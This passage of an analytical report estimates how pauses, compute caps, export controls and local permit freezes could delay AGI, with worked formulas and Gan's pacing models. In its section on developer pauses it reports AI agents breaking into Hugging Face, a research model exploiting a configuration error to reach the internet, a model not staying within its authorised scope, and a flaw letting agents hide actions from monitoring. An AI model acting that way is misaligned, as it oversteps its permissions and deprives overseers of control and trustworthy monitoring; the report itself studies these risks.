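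Stopping a single project would take one decision rather than agreement among several developers. If five developers each had an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing to a pause, the chance that all five would agree is only 33 per cent. Developers can try to coordinate without merging, but competition law makes this risky, and Townhall mentions that the industry has petitioned for an antitrust exemption.

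Pooling might also give the United States a larger lead over China, and so more time to be careful. Forethought thinks the most valuable time to slow down would be between human-level AI and superintelligence. If the project slowed down only then, AGI would still arrive early and only superintelligence would come later. But a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it politically harder to stop, even with a comfortable lead. There would also be fewer outside experts who could recognise a problem and warn the public.

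Forethought tentatively concludes that a single Western project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would give too much power to a few people. It suggests two ways to control a race between several developers instead. A central body could approve each large increase in capability, or the leader could be required to sell rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. In the worked example, a tenfold increase in effective compute equals about eleven months of progress, so the second rule would limit the leader's lead to roughly that long.

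## Whether political and social constraints slow AI research

Political and social constraints have probably slowed AI research very little so far. In 2026 they stopped some training for a few weeks and delayed approvals for new data centres by a few months. But new constraints can appear quickly, and most forecasts don't account for rules that would deliberately delay AGI by holding back the leading developer. Forecasters need a way to distinguish serious constraints from those that only attract news coverage.

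### Forecasts that assume no interference

In their survey's task question, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume no "major negative disruption" to science, but respondents may have disagreed about whether a law capping the size of training runs would count as one. They also asked about 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, and defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year. They told respondents to ignore whether the laboratory would choose to, so those answers don't account for developers deciding to hold back.

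In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began forecasting on the assumption that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervening to slow it (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The group's earlier supplementary material implied that its forecasts were adjusted for such slowdowns, but the three now say that they had hardly thought about them and that some of them had assumed there would be none. It is therefore unclear how much political delay the group's older dates include. The December 2025 version, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, did allow growth in inputs to slow, but the causes it mentions are chip production, investment, recruiting and energy. As of 24 November, the August forecasts were the latest in the AI Futures Project's list of posts.

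A forecaster can correct for the assumption with simple arithmetic. Halstead gives a 60 per cent chance that AI will be able to take over a leading company's coding by January 2030, if progress goes as fast as it technically can. Suppose there is a one in four chance of a serious slowdown, and that it would halve that probability. The overall chance is then

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 30% = 52.5%.

If a slowdown had a 50 per cent chance of happening and would rule out automated coding before 2030, the overall chance of automated coding by then would be 30 per cent. Both slowdowns are hypothetical, but they show that the correction to the forecast can be trivial or very large.

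### Five questions about a constraint

To estimate what a constraint does to research, a forecaster needs to know:

1. Which input does it reduce? A cap on training runs reduces compute, while a rule about chatbots for children mainly affects sales.
2. How much of that input does it cover?
3. Can the work move to another place, another developer or another method?
4. How long will it last?
5. Who can lift it, and what would they gain by lifting it?

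The second, third and fourth answers give a rough measure of the loss. If a constraint covers a share s of an input for t years, and a fraction m of the affected work moves elsewhere, then

lost input = s × (1 − m) × t.

For example, if a state that hosts 10 per cent of new data-centre capacity halts construction for six months, and 60 per cent of the projects go elsewhere, the loss is 0.10 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 2 per cent of one year's additions. A forecaster can use the fifth answer to guess whether the halt will be extended to two years.

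The formula can overstate how much a constraint delays AGI. Limiting something that isn't scarce causes no delay. For example, a late building doesn't slow a developer that had no chips to put in it. And if only one developer has to stop, the first AGI can't arrive later than the next developer would have built it.

### Technologies that people resisted

Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that valuable technologies are not bound to arrive on schedule, and lists some that people have held back because of concerns about safety or ethics. American regulators, for instance, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. Grace adds that progress can stall even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug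 until 1939.

AI Impacts has investigated resistance to nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and trials that infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven other cases that AI Impacts considers plausible but hasn't studied. The collection includes only technologies that people held back, so it can't show how often opposition succeeds.

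Nuclear power is the most useful of these cases because countries with access to the same science made very different choices. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), France gets 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power, while Italy closed all four of its plants by 1990 after a referendum. In the United States, reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost 9 times as much. AI Impacts attributes this to increasingly strict safety rules, some of which changed during construction.

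Poor economics also held back American nuclear power. Construction costs rose in most other countries too, and natural gas later became cheap. AI Impacts estimates that under better rules American nuclear power could cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal, but about the same as gas. Switching a fifth of the country's electricity from coal to nuclear would then save $16 billion a year, while switching it from gas would save almost nothing. AIER (2026), a free-market think tank, blames both technological complexity and government policy. It notes that subsidies introduced in 2005 led builders to start four reactors, but they abandoned two and finished the other two late and far over budget. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists construction delays and cost overruns first among the reasons American hopes for nuclear power keep failing.

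The political and economic causes are hard to separate because opposition can make a technology expensive. Until about 1970, nuclear plants became cheaper as the industry built more of them. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that regulation and protest then reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. The political cause is clearer in Germany, where the government chose to close working plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident. One study estimated that closing half of them added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, while the benefit was about $0.2 billion.

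Political opposition and high costs also both held back supersonic airliners. Congress stopped paying for an American one in 1971, partly because people objected to the noise, and in 1973 the government banned civil supersonic flights over land. The Anglo-French Concorde could still legally cross the Atlantic, and did so until 2003, but only British Airways and Air France bought it. Its fuel costs would probably have kept it rare even without the ban, but the ban also shrank the market for later designs by closing off most routes within the United States.

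The limits on human germline editing, which changes genes that children inherit, are closer to purely social. In 2018 He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls in China, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Grace considers the case notable because countries have barely pursued the technology, even without an explicit agreement, although she thinks it would make them more competitive. Countries may be less tempted than she suggests, because editing is still risky and parents can often avoid inherited diseases by screening embryos. A government would also wait decades for any national advantage, whereas AI developers expect to profit within a few years.

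The nearest precedent for a pause by AI developers is probably one that biologists arranged in 1974, when researchers who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms agreed to stop certain experiments. At a conference at Asilomar in California the next year, they settled on safety rules that allowed most of the work to go ahead. Researchers can therefore pause some of their own work, but this pause was short and ended once they had workable rules.

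AI Impacts doubts that all of this carries over to AI. Scientists could keep geoengineering research off limits because the field was small and new, whereas thousands of people have already built careers in AI. The benefits of nuclear power came partly as cleaner air, which no company can sell, while an AI developer can charge for its models. Regulators in medicine and nuclear power also have an incentive to refuse approval, because people blame them for a bad approval and give them little credit for a good one. Developers in the United States don't need a regulator's approval to train a model, so no regulator there has that incentive yet.

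Enforcement might be easier for AI than AI Impacts expected in 2023, when it warned that a data centre training an AI model could be hard to tell from one updating a search engine. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, proposes that countries verify one another's AI projects. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 per cent of the relevant compute sits in data centres large enough for governments to declare and inspect, and inspection equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

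### The Texas freeze

The largest recent test of local opposition has been in Texas. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data-centre project trying to join the state's main grid, and stopped new approvals until the audit was complete (The National Law Review, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections*, 2026). Customers had asked to connect 474 GW, about 90 per cent of it for data centres, according to Casper's *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (2026). The grid's record peak demand was 91 GW.

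The order was less drastic than it sounded. It exempted approved sites already under construction, sites that generate their own power, and parts of Texas outside the main grid, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). ERCOT, the company that runs the grid, had already been planning some audits. Cobler (2026), in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*, describes the order as changing their timetable and adding requirements.

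Three days after the order, the energy research firm BNEF projected that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion, according to Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*. All the AI chips running in the world at the end of 2025 used about 17 GW, assuming they all needed as much power as OpenAI's did. Developers could not soon have filled nearly three times that capacity with chips. The chair of the state's utility regulator had said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here", according to Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*.

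Construction of the most advanced projects continued. Oracle announced on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings at the Stargate campus in Abilene, and Epoch AI puts those six at 618 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, in the middle of the freeze, but Oracle hasn't confirmed this.

On 21 September Abbott extended the freeze to environmental permits. Campaigners then found that the state's environmental agency was still clearing some construction permits. The agency said it suspended those permits, and it shut down its automated filing system. It resumed normal reviews on 16 November, ending the permit freeze after eight weeks and before ERCOT had published any findings. It apparently issued the first new permit to SpaceX for a $24 billion project. The pause on grid connections was to last until the audit ended, and ERCOT plans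 to report the results on 10 December, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

A second freeze may follow. Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that she promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers agree on stricter rules. Its effect would depend heavily on whether it covered sites with their own power plants, which the first freeze on grid connections did not. In Virginia, the board of Loudoun County, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, also voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline carried alongside DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

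It is too early to measure how much any of this slows AI research. A data centre usually takes one to two years to build, so most projects that lost a few months in late 2026 would otherwise have opened in 2028. By then, shortages of chips or power may be holding back the same projects anyway.

### Export controls, laws and public opinion

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia's August 2026 revenue forecast assumed no data-centre sales to China, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026), though this may be partly because China has discouraged such purchases. Chinese companies owned about 5 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead think 12 per cent is a reasonable figure for China's share in 2026, but say they don't have a great sense of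 it.

Export controls mainly change who gets AI chips. While chips are scarce, those that Chinese companies can't buy go to other customers, so the world's total supply hardly falls. If an American company is going to build AGI first, the controls might even let it do so slightly sooner.

Most AI legislation doesn't limit how much compute developers may use for training. The European Union has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (WXXI News, *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*). Complying with these laws takes staff time and could delay some products, but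 neither law limits training compute.

Public opinion affects research only when it changes what officials, investors or companies do. It can change what officials do, as in Texas, where Abbott had welcomed the industry before opposition grew in both parties. National opinion has moved less than some forecasters expected. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead say the prediction about AI's public prominence was the biggest error among the *AI 2027* predictions they checked. The survey they had chosen to test it showed no progress towards the predicted level, though they suspect the survey was a poor measure.

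### Pauses by the developers

The clearest interruptions to research have come from AI developers themselves. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026).

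OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This pause covered training of its most capable models and much of their internal use. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after stopping.

Together the two pauses lasted 25 days. They did not stop all of OpenAI's research, but if they had, the company would have lost about 7 per cent of a year's work. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 28 per cent of the combined compute of the five best-equipped developers. If the September pause had left all of OpenAI's compute idle, the five together would have lost less than 1 per cent of a year's compute.

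OpenAI's precautions may slow research for longer than the pauses did. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training now runs without internet access. OpenAI has also tightened its monitoring and network restrictions. Researchers may need more time to set up experiments under these conditions, but nobody has published an estimate of how much more.

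OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Shelving a model costs a developer revenue, but the researchers keep what they learned from training it. The delay was short in this case, since Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

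*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. Anthropic did not publish how much of its training this affected. If staff could move the chips from the paused work to other training, the pause would have slowed research less than its length suggests.

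The table applies the five questions to each constraint and gives its latest known position.

| Constraint | Input affected, and how much | Can the work move? | How long | Who can lift it | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas freeze | Power for new sites, up to 49.8 GW in one projection | Yes, to other grids or sites with their own power | Permits: 8 weeks. Grid connections: from 3 August until the audit ends | Governor and regulators | None yet |
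| Chip export controls | Chips for China, which has perhaps 5–12% of world compute | Other buyers take the chips | Since 2022 | US government | Less compute in China, little change in the world total |
| EU high-risk rules | Staff time and some sales | Partly | From December 2027 | EU lawmakers | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Staff time | Hardly | From January 2027 | State lawmakers | None |
| Public opposition | Sites and permits | Often | Continuing | Voters and officials | Local delays only |
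| OpenAI's training pauses | Training of its most capable models | Yes, to rivals | Two weeks, then 11 days | OpenAI | Lost training time, amount of compute unpublished |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Revenue | Customers can use other models | A later version was in testing by November | OpenAI | None known |
| Anthropic's paused environments | Some training, share unpublished | Chips could do other training | Several weeks | Anthropic | Some lost training, amount unpublished |

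Only pauses by developers have demonstrably interrupted research at the leading companies, and the evidence for these pauses comes mostly from the companies' own statements. Export controls have limited China's supply of chips. AI laws have so far only set out duties that will apply later.

### Whether the limits will tighten

Those who expect more restraint can point out that the pauses of 2026 began with AI systems doing things their developers had not authorised. More capable systems could cause worse incidents. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

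Industry leaders have also called for a slowdown, both in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter and in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). But the only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was admitting evaluators, which Altman promised to match. Evaluators may find reasons to slow down, but their presence doesn't reduce compute or research.

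Anthropic's new safety policy of February 2026 dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The leading companies are close, which makes a pause less likely under that policy. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, implied in September that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down.

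The US government is unlikely to impose a halt under its present leadership. In September President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The controls he agreed with AI companies that month are voluntary. Trump could change his mind, as Abbott did, but he would have to abandon a position he has repeatedly taken in public.

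Rivalry with China is the usual argument against an American slowdown. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the best Chinese models about four months behind the best American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index, though they suspect the real gap is larger. If all American developers stopped, Chinese developers might match today's American models within months. Their progress from there to AGI would be slower, because they have far fewer chips and would no longer have new American models to learn from. An American halt could therefore delay the first AGI by much more than four months, but the United States might lose its lead, which would make the halt harder for an American politician to defend.

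An agreement that included China would remove that difficulty, but even its advocates don't expect one. *AI 2040: Plan A* gives its plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, as Rodriguez and Cox report. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but neither measure limits what a developer may train.

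Grace warns against dismissing a slowdown because it can't last forever, since real delays are finite. The same reasoning applies to forecasts. More pauses lasting days or weeks seem likely, but they would barely delay AGI. A restriction on every leading developer for a year or more would delay it considerably, and on present evidence such a restriction has a modest probability. A serious accident could raise that probability quickly. After the Fukushima accident, Germany's government took only months to reverse its recent decision to keep its nuclear plants running longer.

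## Working out the delay from a pause or a cap on compute

A one-year pause would not necessarily delay AGI by a year. Developers would lose a year of research, but they might keep receiving new chips and could then use them all once the pause ended. The delay depends on which inputs stop growing, how fast developers catch up afterwards, and whether anyone else keeps working during the pause.

### A one-year pause in the worked example

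Suppose that every developer in the worked example stops training and research for a year but keeps installing chips. When the pause ends, they have 4 times the compute and the same methods as before. Without the pause their methods would also have been 3 times as good, so they are behind by a factor of 3. Effective compute normally grows 12-fold a year, so the delay is

ln 3 / ln 12 ≈ 0.44 years,

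or a little over five months. If the stock of chips stops growing too, the delay is a full year.

This assumes that methods improve 3-fold a year again after the pause. They might improve faster for a while, because researchers would have 4 times as much experiment compute as when they stopped. If experiment compute is the only research input and λ is 1, the ideas equation implies that researchers would make up nearly all the lost progress before AGI arrived. If λ is 0.5 instead, the delay would be about five weeks.

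| What happens in a one-year pause starting now | Delay to AGI |
|---|---|
| Chips keep arriving, and methods catch up as the ideas equation implies (λ = 1) | About a week |
| Chips keep arriving, and methods go back to improving 3-fold a year | 0.44 years |
| Investors buy fewer chips, so compute only doubles during the pause | 0.72 years |
| No new chips arrive | 1 year |

The first row is hard to believe. Researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, and four times as many chips won't make each experiment finish in a quarter of the time. A very large training run takes months. Some staff would have left during the pause, and developers might have promised the new chips to customers. But researchers could spend the pause planning experiments, which would shorten the delay.

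The timing of the pause matters if AGI is close. Without a pause, AGI arrives after 2.8 years. If a one-year pause starts after 2.5 years, developers have more than enough effective compute by the time it ends, but they can't use it until then, so AGI arrives after 3.5 years. The delay is about 0.7 years instead of 0.44. A one-year pause that begins just before AGI would have arrived delays it by the full year.

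### How a cap on training compute loosens

A government could instead limit the compute used in any one training run. If it fixed the limit at the size of today's largest run and training methods became three times as efficient each year, a model trained at the limit three years from now would have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times the effective compute of today's best model. To keep effective compute constant, the government would have to cut the limit by two thirds every year.

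In the worked example, AGI needs a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute. Better methods alone would take ln 1,000 / ln 3, or 6.3 years, to supply that, so a fixed cap at today's level would delay AGI by about 3.5 years. A cap more than about 47 times today's level wouldn't delay AGI, because developers wouldn't need a larger run to reach it.

These figures are based on the assumption that a cap on training runs does not affect research into methods. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes slowing that research too, by capping the total compute a company uses for research and development. A progressive tax would apply below that cap, and a separate limit on single training runs would guard against evasion.

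The choice between the two kinds of cap matters a lot if methods depend only on experiment compute, as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Under the ideas equation with λ equal to 1, three years of research with today's compute would make methods only 3.7 times as good, instead of 27 times.

| Cap, relative to today's compute | Wait for AGI if the cap covers only single training runs | Wait if it covers all research compute |
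|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 6.3 years | Thousands of years |
| 10 times | 4.2 years | 25 years |
| 30 times | 3.2 years | 3.7 years |
| 50 times | 2.8 years | 2.8 years |

The "thousands of years" figure is too long to take literally, because in that time people or AI systems would surely find improvements that needed few experiments. The effect of a cap on all research compute is probably between the figures in the two columns.

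### How much compute past innovations needed

One way to narrow that range is to look at how much compute researchers used to develop the methods developers use now. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind the pre-training of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it, where the paper gave enough detail. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible compute to develop. Many of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers could check them without training a whole model, though a short test sometimes needed many chips.

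Barnett then counted how many of the innovations could have been developed under various compute caps. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half, as would a cap of eight H100 chips. He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow the development of methods dramatically.

But if losing half of all innovations halved the rate of improvement on a logarithmic scale, methods would improve only 1.7-fold a year. A model trained at a fixed cap would then gain about 5-fold in three years instead of 27-fold, and the 6.3-year wait in the worked example would double. Barnett's figures suggest that methods would keep improving under a strict cap, but we can't tell from them how fast.

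Counting innovations also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. Researchers under a tight cap might still have invented the transformer, but they would have gained much less from it, because its advantage grows with scale.

The study probably understates how much compute researchers used, because it leaves out unpublished failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, post-training, and methods that companies keep secret. But Barnett points out that researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully, so they might not have needed as much as they used.

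Caps may also have more effect in future. Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that continues, the median requirements for such innovations in 2028 will be about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might then slow the development of new methods, though they would be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train the largest models in 2025.

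### The AI Futures Project's options

Governments could also control how developers use their compute, rather than how much they have. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) describes four ways the United States could do this. The group mainly aims to reduce the risk of human extinction or a permanent AI takeover, and it wants strong measures in place by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone it calls Automated Coder.

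The simplest option is a pause in improving the most advanced models. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Companies could still generate training data for later use and find ways to run existing models more cheaply, so some progress would continue.

Under another option, companies would have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. They would have to publish the safety research, including nearly all the code, so if a company secretly used this compute to improve its models, its competitors could read what it discovered.

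Instead of these minimum shares, companies could be allowed to use only older AI models for AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow research most when models were improving fastest.

The group would prefer a limit on risk, if regulators could make it work. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, which would have to stay below a threshold such as 1 per cent a month. The group admits that these estimates would be subjective and that companies would put pressure on the assessors.

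### Gan's comparison of pacing rules

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, turned these options into a mathematical model. It covers the period from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AGI would arrive somewhere within this period. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, measures progress on a scale F from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The speed of progress is

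dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is a company's total compute and x is the share it uses to make models more capable. The factor φ(F) measures how productive research is with the AI models available at the time, and it rises tenfold over the period. The exponent ε is the elasticity of research speed to compute. Gan sets it at 0.5, so quadrupling research compute doubles research speed. Compute doubles every six months, and a company normally uses half of it to improve its models, 5 per cent for safety research and the rest for customers.

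At full speed the period takes 18 months. If a company stops this research for the first 12 months and then returns to its usual half share, it finishes only 5.2 months late, because it has 4 times the compute when it restarts. The delay in the worked example is almost the same, at 0.44 years (about 5.3 months), but this is a coincidence. Developers catch up in Gan's model because more compute speeds up research, and in the worked example because the stored chips allow larger training runs.

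The delay depends on when AGI arrives within the period. The first milestone after the pause comes 12 months late, while one halfway along the scale comes about 6 months late. The delay also depends on the elasticity, ε, which Gan assumed rather than measured. With the same 18-month period, his formula gives a final delay of 2.8 months if ε is 1 and 7.6 months if it is 0.25. An ε of 0.25 would be more realistic if most experiments had to run one after another.

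A company could also choose not to catch up. After a year's wait it has 4 times the compute, so it can repeat the original research path with one eighth of its compute instead of one half. Every milestone then comes exactly a year late, and the company can use the spare compute for safety research or to serve customers. A regulator could therefore limit the share of compute that goes to research after a one-year pause, so that the pause delays milestones by the full year.

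Gan compared six rules. He set five of them so that at least one milestone would arrive about a year late. The sixth takes compute only from customers, so it causes no delay. He calculated the delays for the two pauses by applying his formula to the start dates he chose.

| Rule | Setting in Gan's scenario | Delay at the end of the period | Chance of catastrophe (75% at full speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
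| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 7.7% of compute left for improving models | 12 months | 16% |
| Pause with extra safety research | 12 months, from month 1.5 | 5.6 months | 20% |
| Minimum share for safety, taken from customers | Research to improve models unchanged | None | 46% |
| Pause with all compute serving customers | 12 months, from month 10 | 8.5 months | 63% |
| Limit on monthly risk | About 1.6% per company, with three companies | Up to 12 months | 65% |
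| Older models for AI research | Models at least 21 months old | Up to 12 months | 68% |

The first rule cuts the research share by about 85 per cent but lengthens the period only from 18 months to 30. With an elasticity of 0.5, that cut slows research by a factor of about 2.5 at a given level of compute and capability, and growth in compute offsets part of the slowdown.

A forecaster can calculate the delay caused by a rule that fixes compute shares. The delay caused by a limit on risk is much less certain because it depends on how productive safety research is. If that research were half as productive as Gan assumes, keeping to the same limit would delay a milestone by 25 months. If it were a quarter as productive, the delay would be 52 months.

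These numbers rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements. The 18-month period, the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the year of delay that a rival's progress would allow all come from the group's worked example. Gan also fitted the productivity of safety research to the group's guess that regulation could reduce the risk to about 40 per cent. He assumes that companies obey the rules and that their compute grows equally fast whichever rules apply. But a company allowed to use only a little of its compute to improve its models might buy fewer chips, or buy more to restore its research speed. Because the results follow from the group's assumptions, they are not separate evidence of when AGI will arrive.

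### Progress by rivals

So far the calculations apply to a single developer or to all developers acting together. If only the leader stops, the first AGI may come from someone else, so the calculation needs another step:

delay to the first AGI = the smaller of (the leader's delay) and (the leader's head start + the next developer's own delay).

Suppose a rule delays the leader by a year and the next developer is six months behind. If that developer carries on as before, the first AGI comes six months late. If it instead loses three months because it has no new leading models to learn from, the first AGI comes nine months late. The first AGI comes a full year late only if that developer loses at least six months.

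A pause by one American company would have very little effect. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.1 times as much compute as Google DeepMind. If their methods were equally good, this put OpenAI about two weeks ahead in the worked example. During a long pause, the companies that rent chips to OpenAI might also rent some of them to its competitors instead.

If all American companies stopped, the next developer would probably be Chinese. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress halted. It expects catching up to take longer than the current lead because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and algorithms, and would have less to learn as they got closer.

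Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts this into a formula. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

ln(1 + u) / δ months.

Here δ is the fraction of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and u is how much faster the follower progresses from that learning than from its own research when the halt begins. In Gan's scenario, learning from the leader accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. That figure comes from inputs he chose to reproduce a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up, not from measurement.

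A follower can also overtake a halted leader without reaching AGI first. Gan describes a case in which the leader pauses for three years while the follower carries on. The follower overtakes it after a year but then progresses slowly, because its research is about 13 per cent as fast as the leader's would be at the same level and date. The leader restarts with its accumulated compute and still reaches AGI first, at month 39.6 instead of month 18. In this case, a pause by one country delays the first arrival of AGI by almost 22 months, even though the other country never agreed to slow down.

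A government probably wouldn't wait two years after a rival overtook it. The AI Futures Project thinks pacing within one country can gain at most about a year. In Gan's scenario, an American pause of that length at the start would delay the end of the period by only about five months if companies then returned to full speed.

An international agreement could last much longer, and the AI Futures Project believes one could gain years, potentially decades. In its scenario *AI 2040*, action by the American and Chinese governments moves superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. This is not a ten-year delay to AGI because, as Gan describes the plan, the long pause starts in 2035, when AI is already at the level of top human experts.

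### Whether a pause only stores up progress

The worked example partly supports the argument, made by people who doubt the value of pauses, that delayed progress comes all at once when a pause ends. After a one-year pause, developers can use 4 times as much compute almost immediately, which equals nearly seven months of ordinary progress. After a five-year pause, they would have 1,024 times as much, enough for AGI with today's methods. AGI would still come 2.2 years later than without the pause, but it could follow within months of the restart. Chip production is unlikely to grow that fast for five years, so the actual increase would be smaller.

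Accumulating hardware can also make an agreement harder to keep. In Gan's scenario, a follower that secretly broke a joint pause at the start would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After one year of the pause it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because its compute had kept growing. Inspectors would therefore have less and less time to detect cheating. With the values Gan invented for each country's costs and benefits, both would be willing to pay for enough monitoring until month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8.

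The AI Futures Project calls the unused compute "dry tinder" and warns that it could lead to very rapid progress if an agreement collapsed. *AI 2040* therefore includes a plan for "mutually assured compute destruction". *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* adds that a badly run pause could use up political support and a country's lead without making AI safer. Even so, a simple slowdown is probably better than nothing, according to the essay.

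*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* accepts that built-up progress is a real drawback, but argues that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference. The arithmetic supports this as far as AGI's arrival date is concerned. If methods stood still for a year and then improved at their usual rate, compute would have to grow more than 12-fold during that year for the pause to bring AGI forward. Stored chips shorten the delay but are unlikely to eliminate it.

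The danger of faster progress after a pause is harder to judge. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly 5 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because companies then spend less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels. But the model assumes advancing from one level to the next is equally risky at any speed. If rushing makes each advance more dangerous, as critics of pauses fear, the same pause could raise the risk. Limiting the research share after the pause would prevent the rush and preserve more of the delay, but the government would have to keep enforcing the limit.
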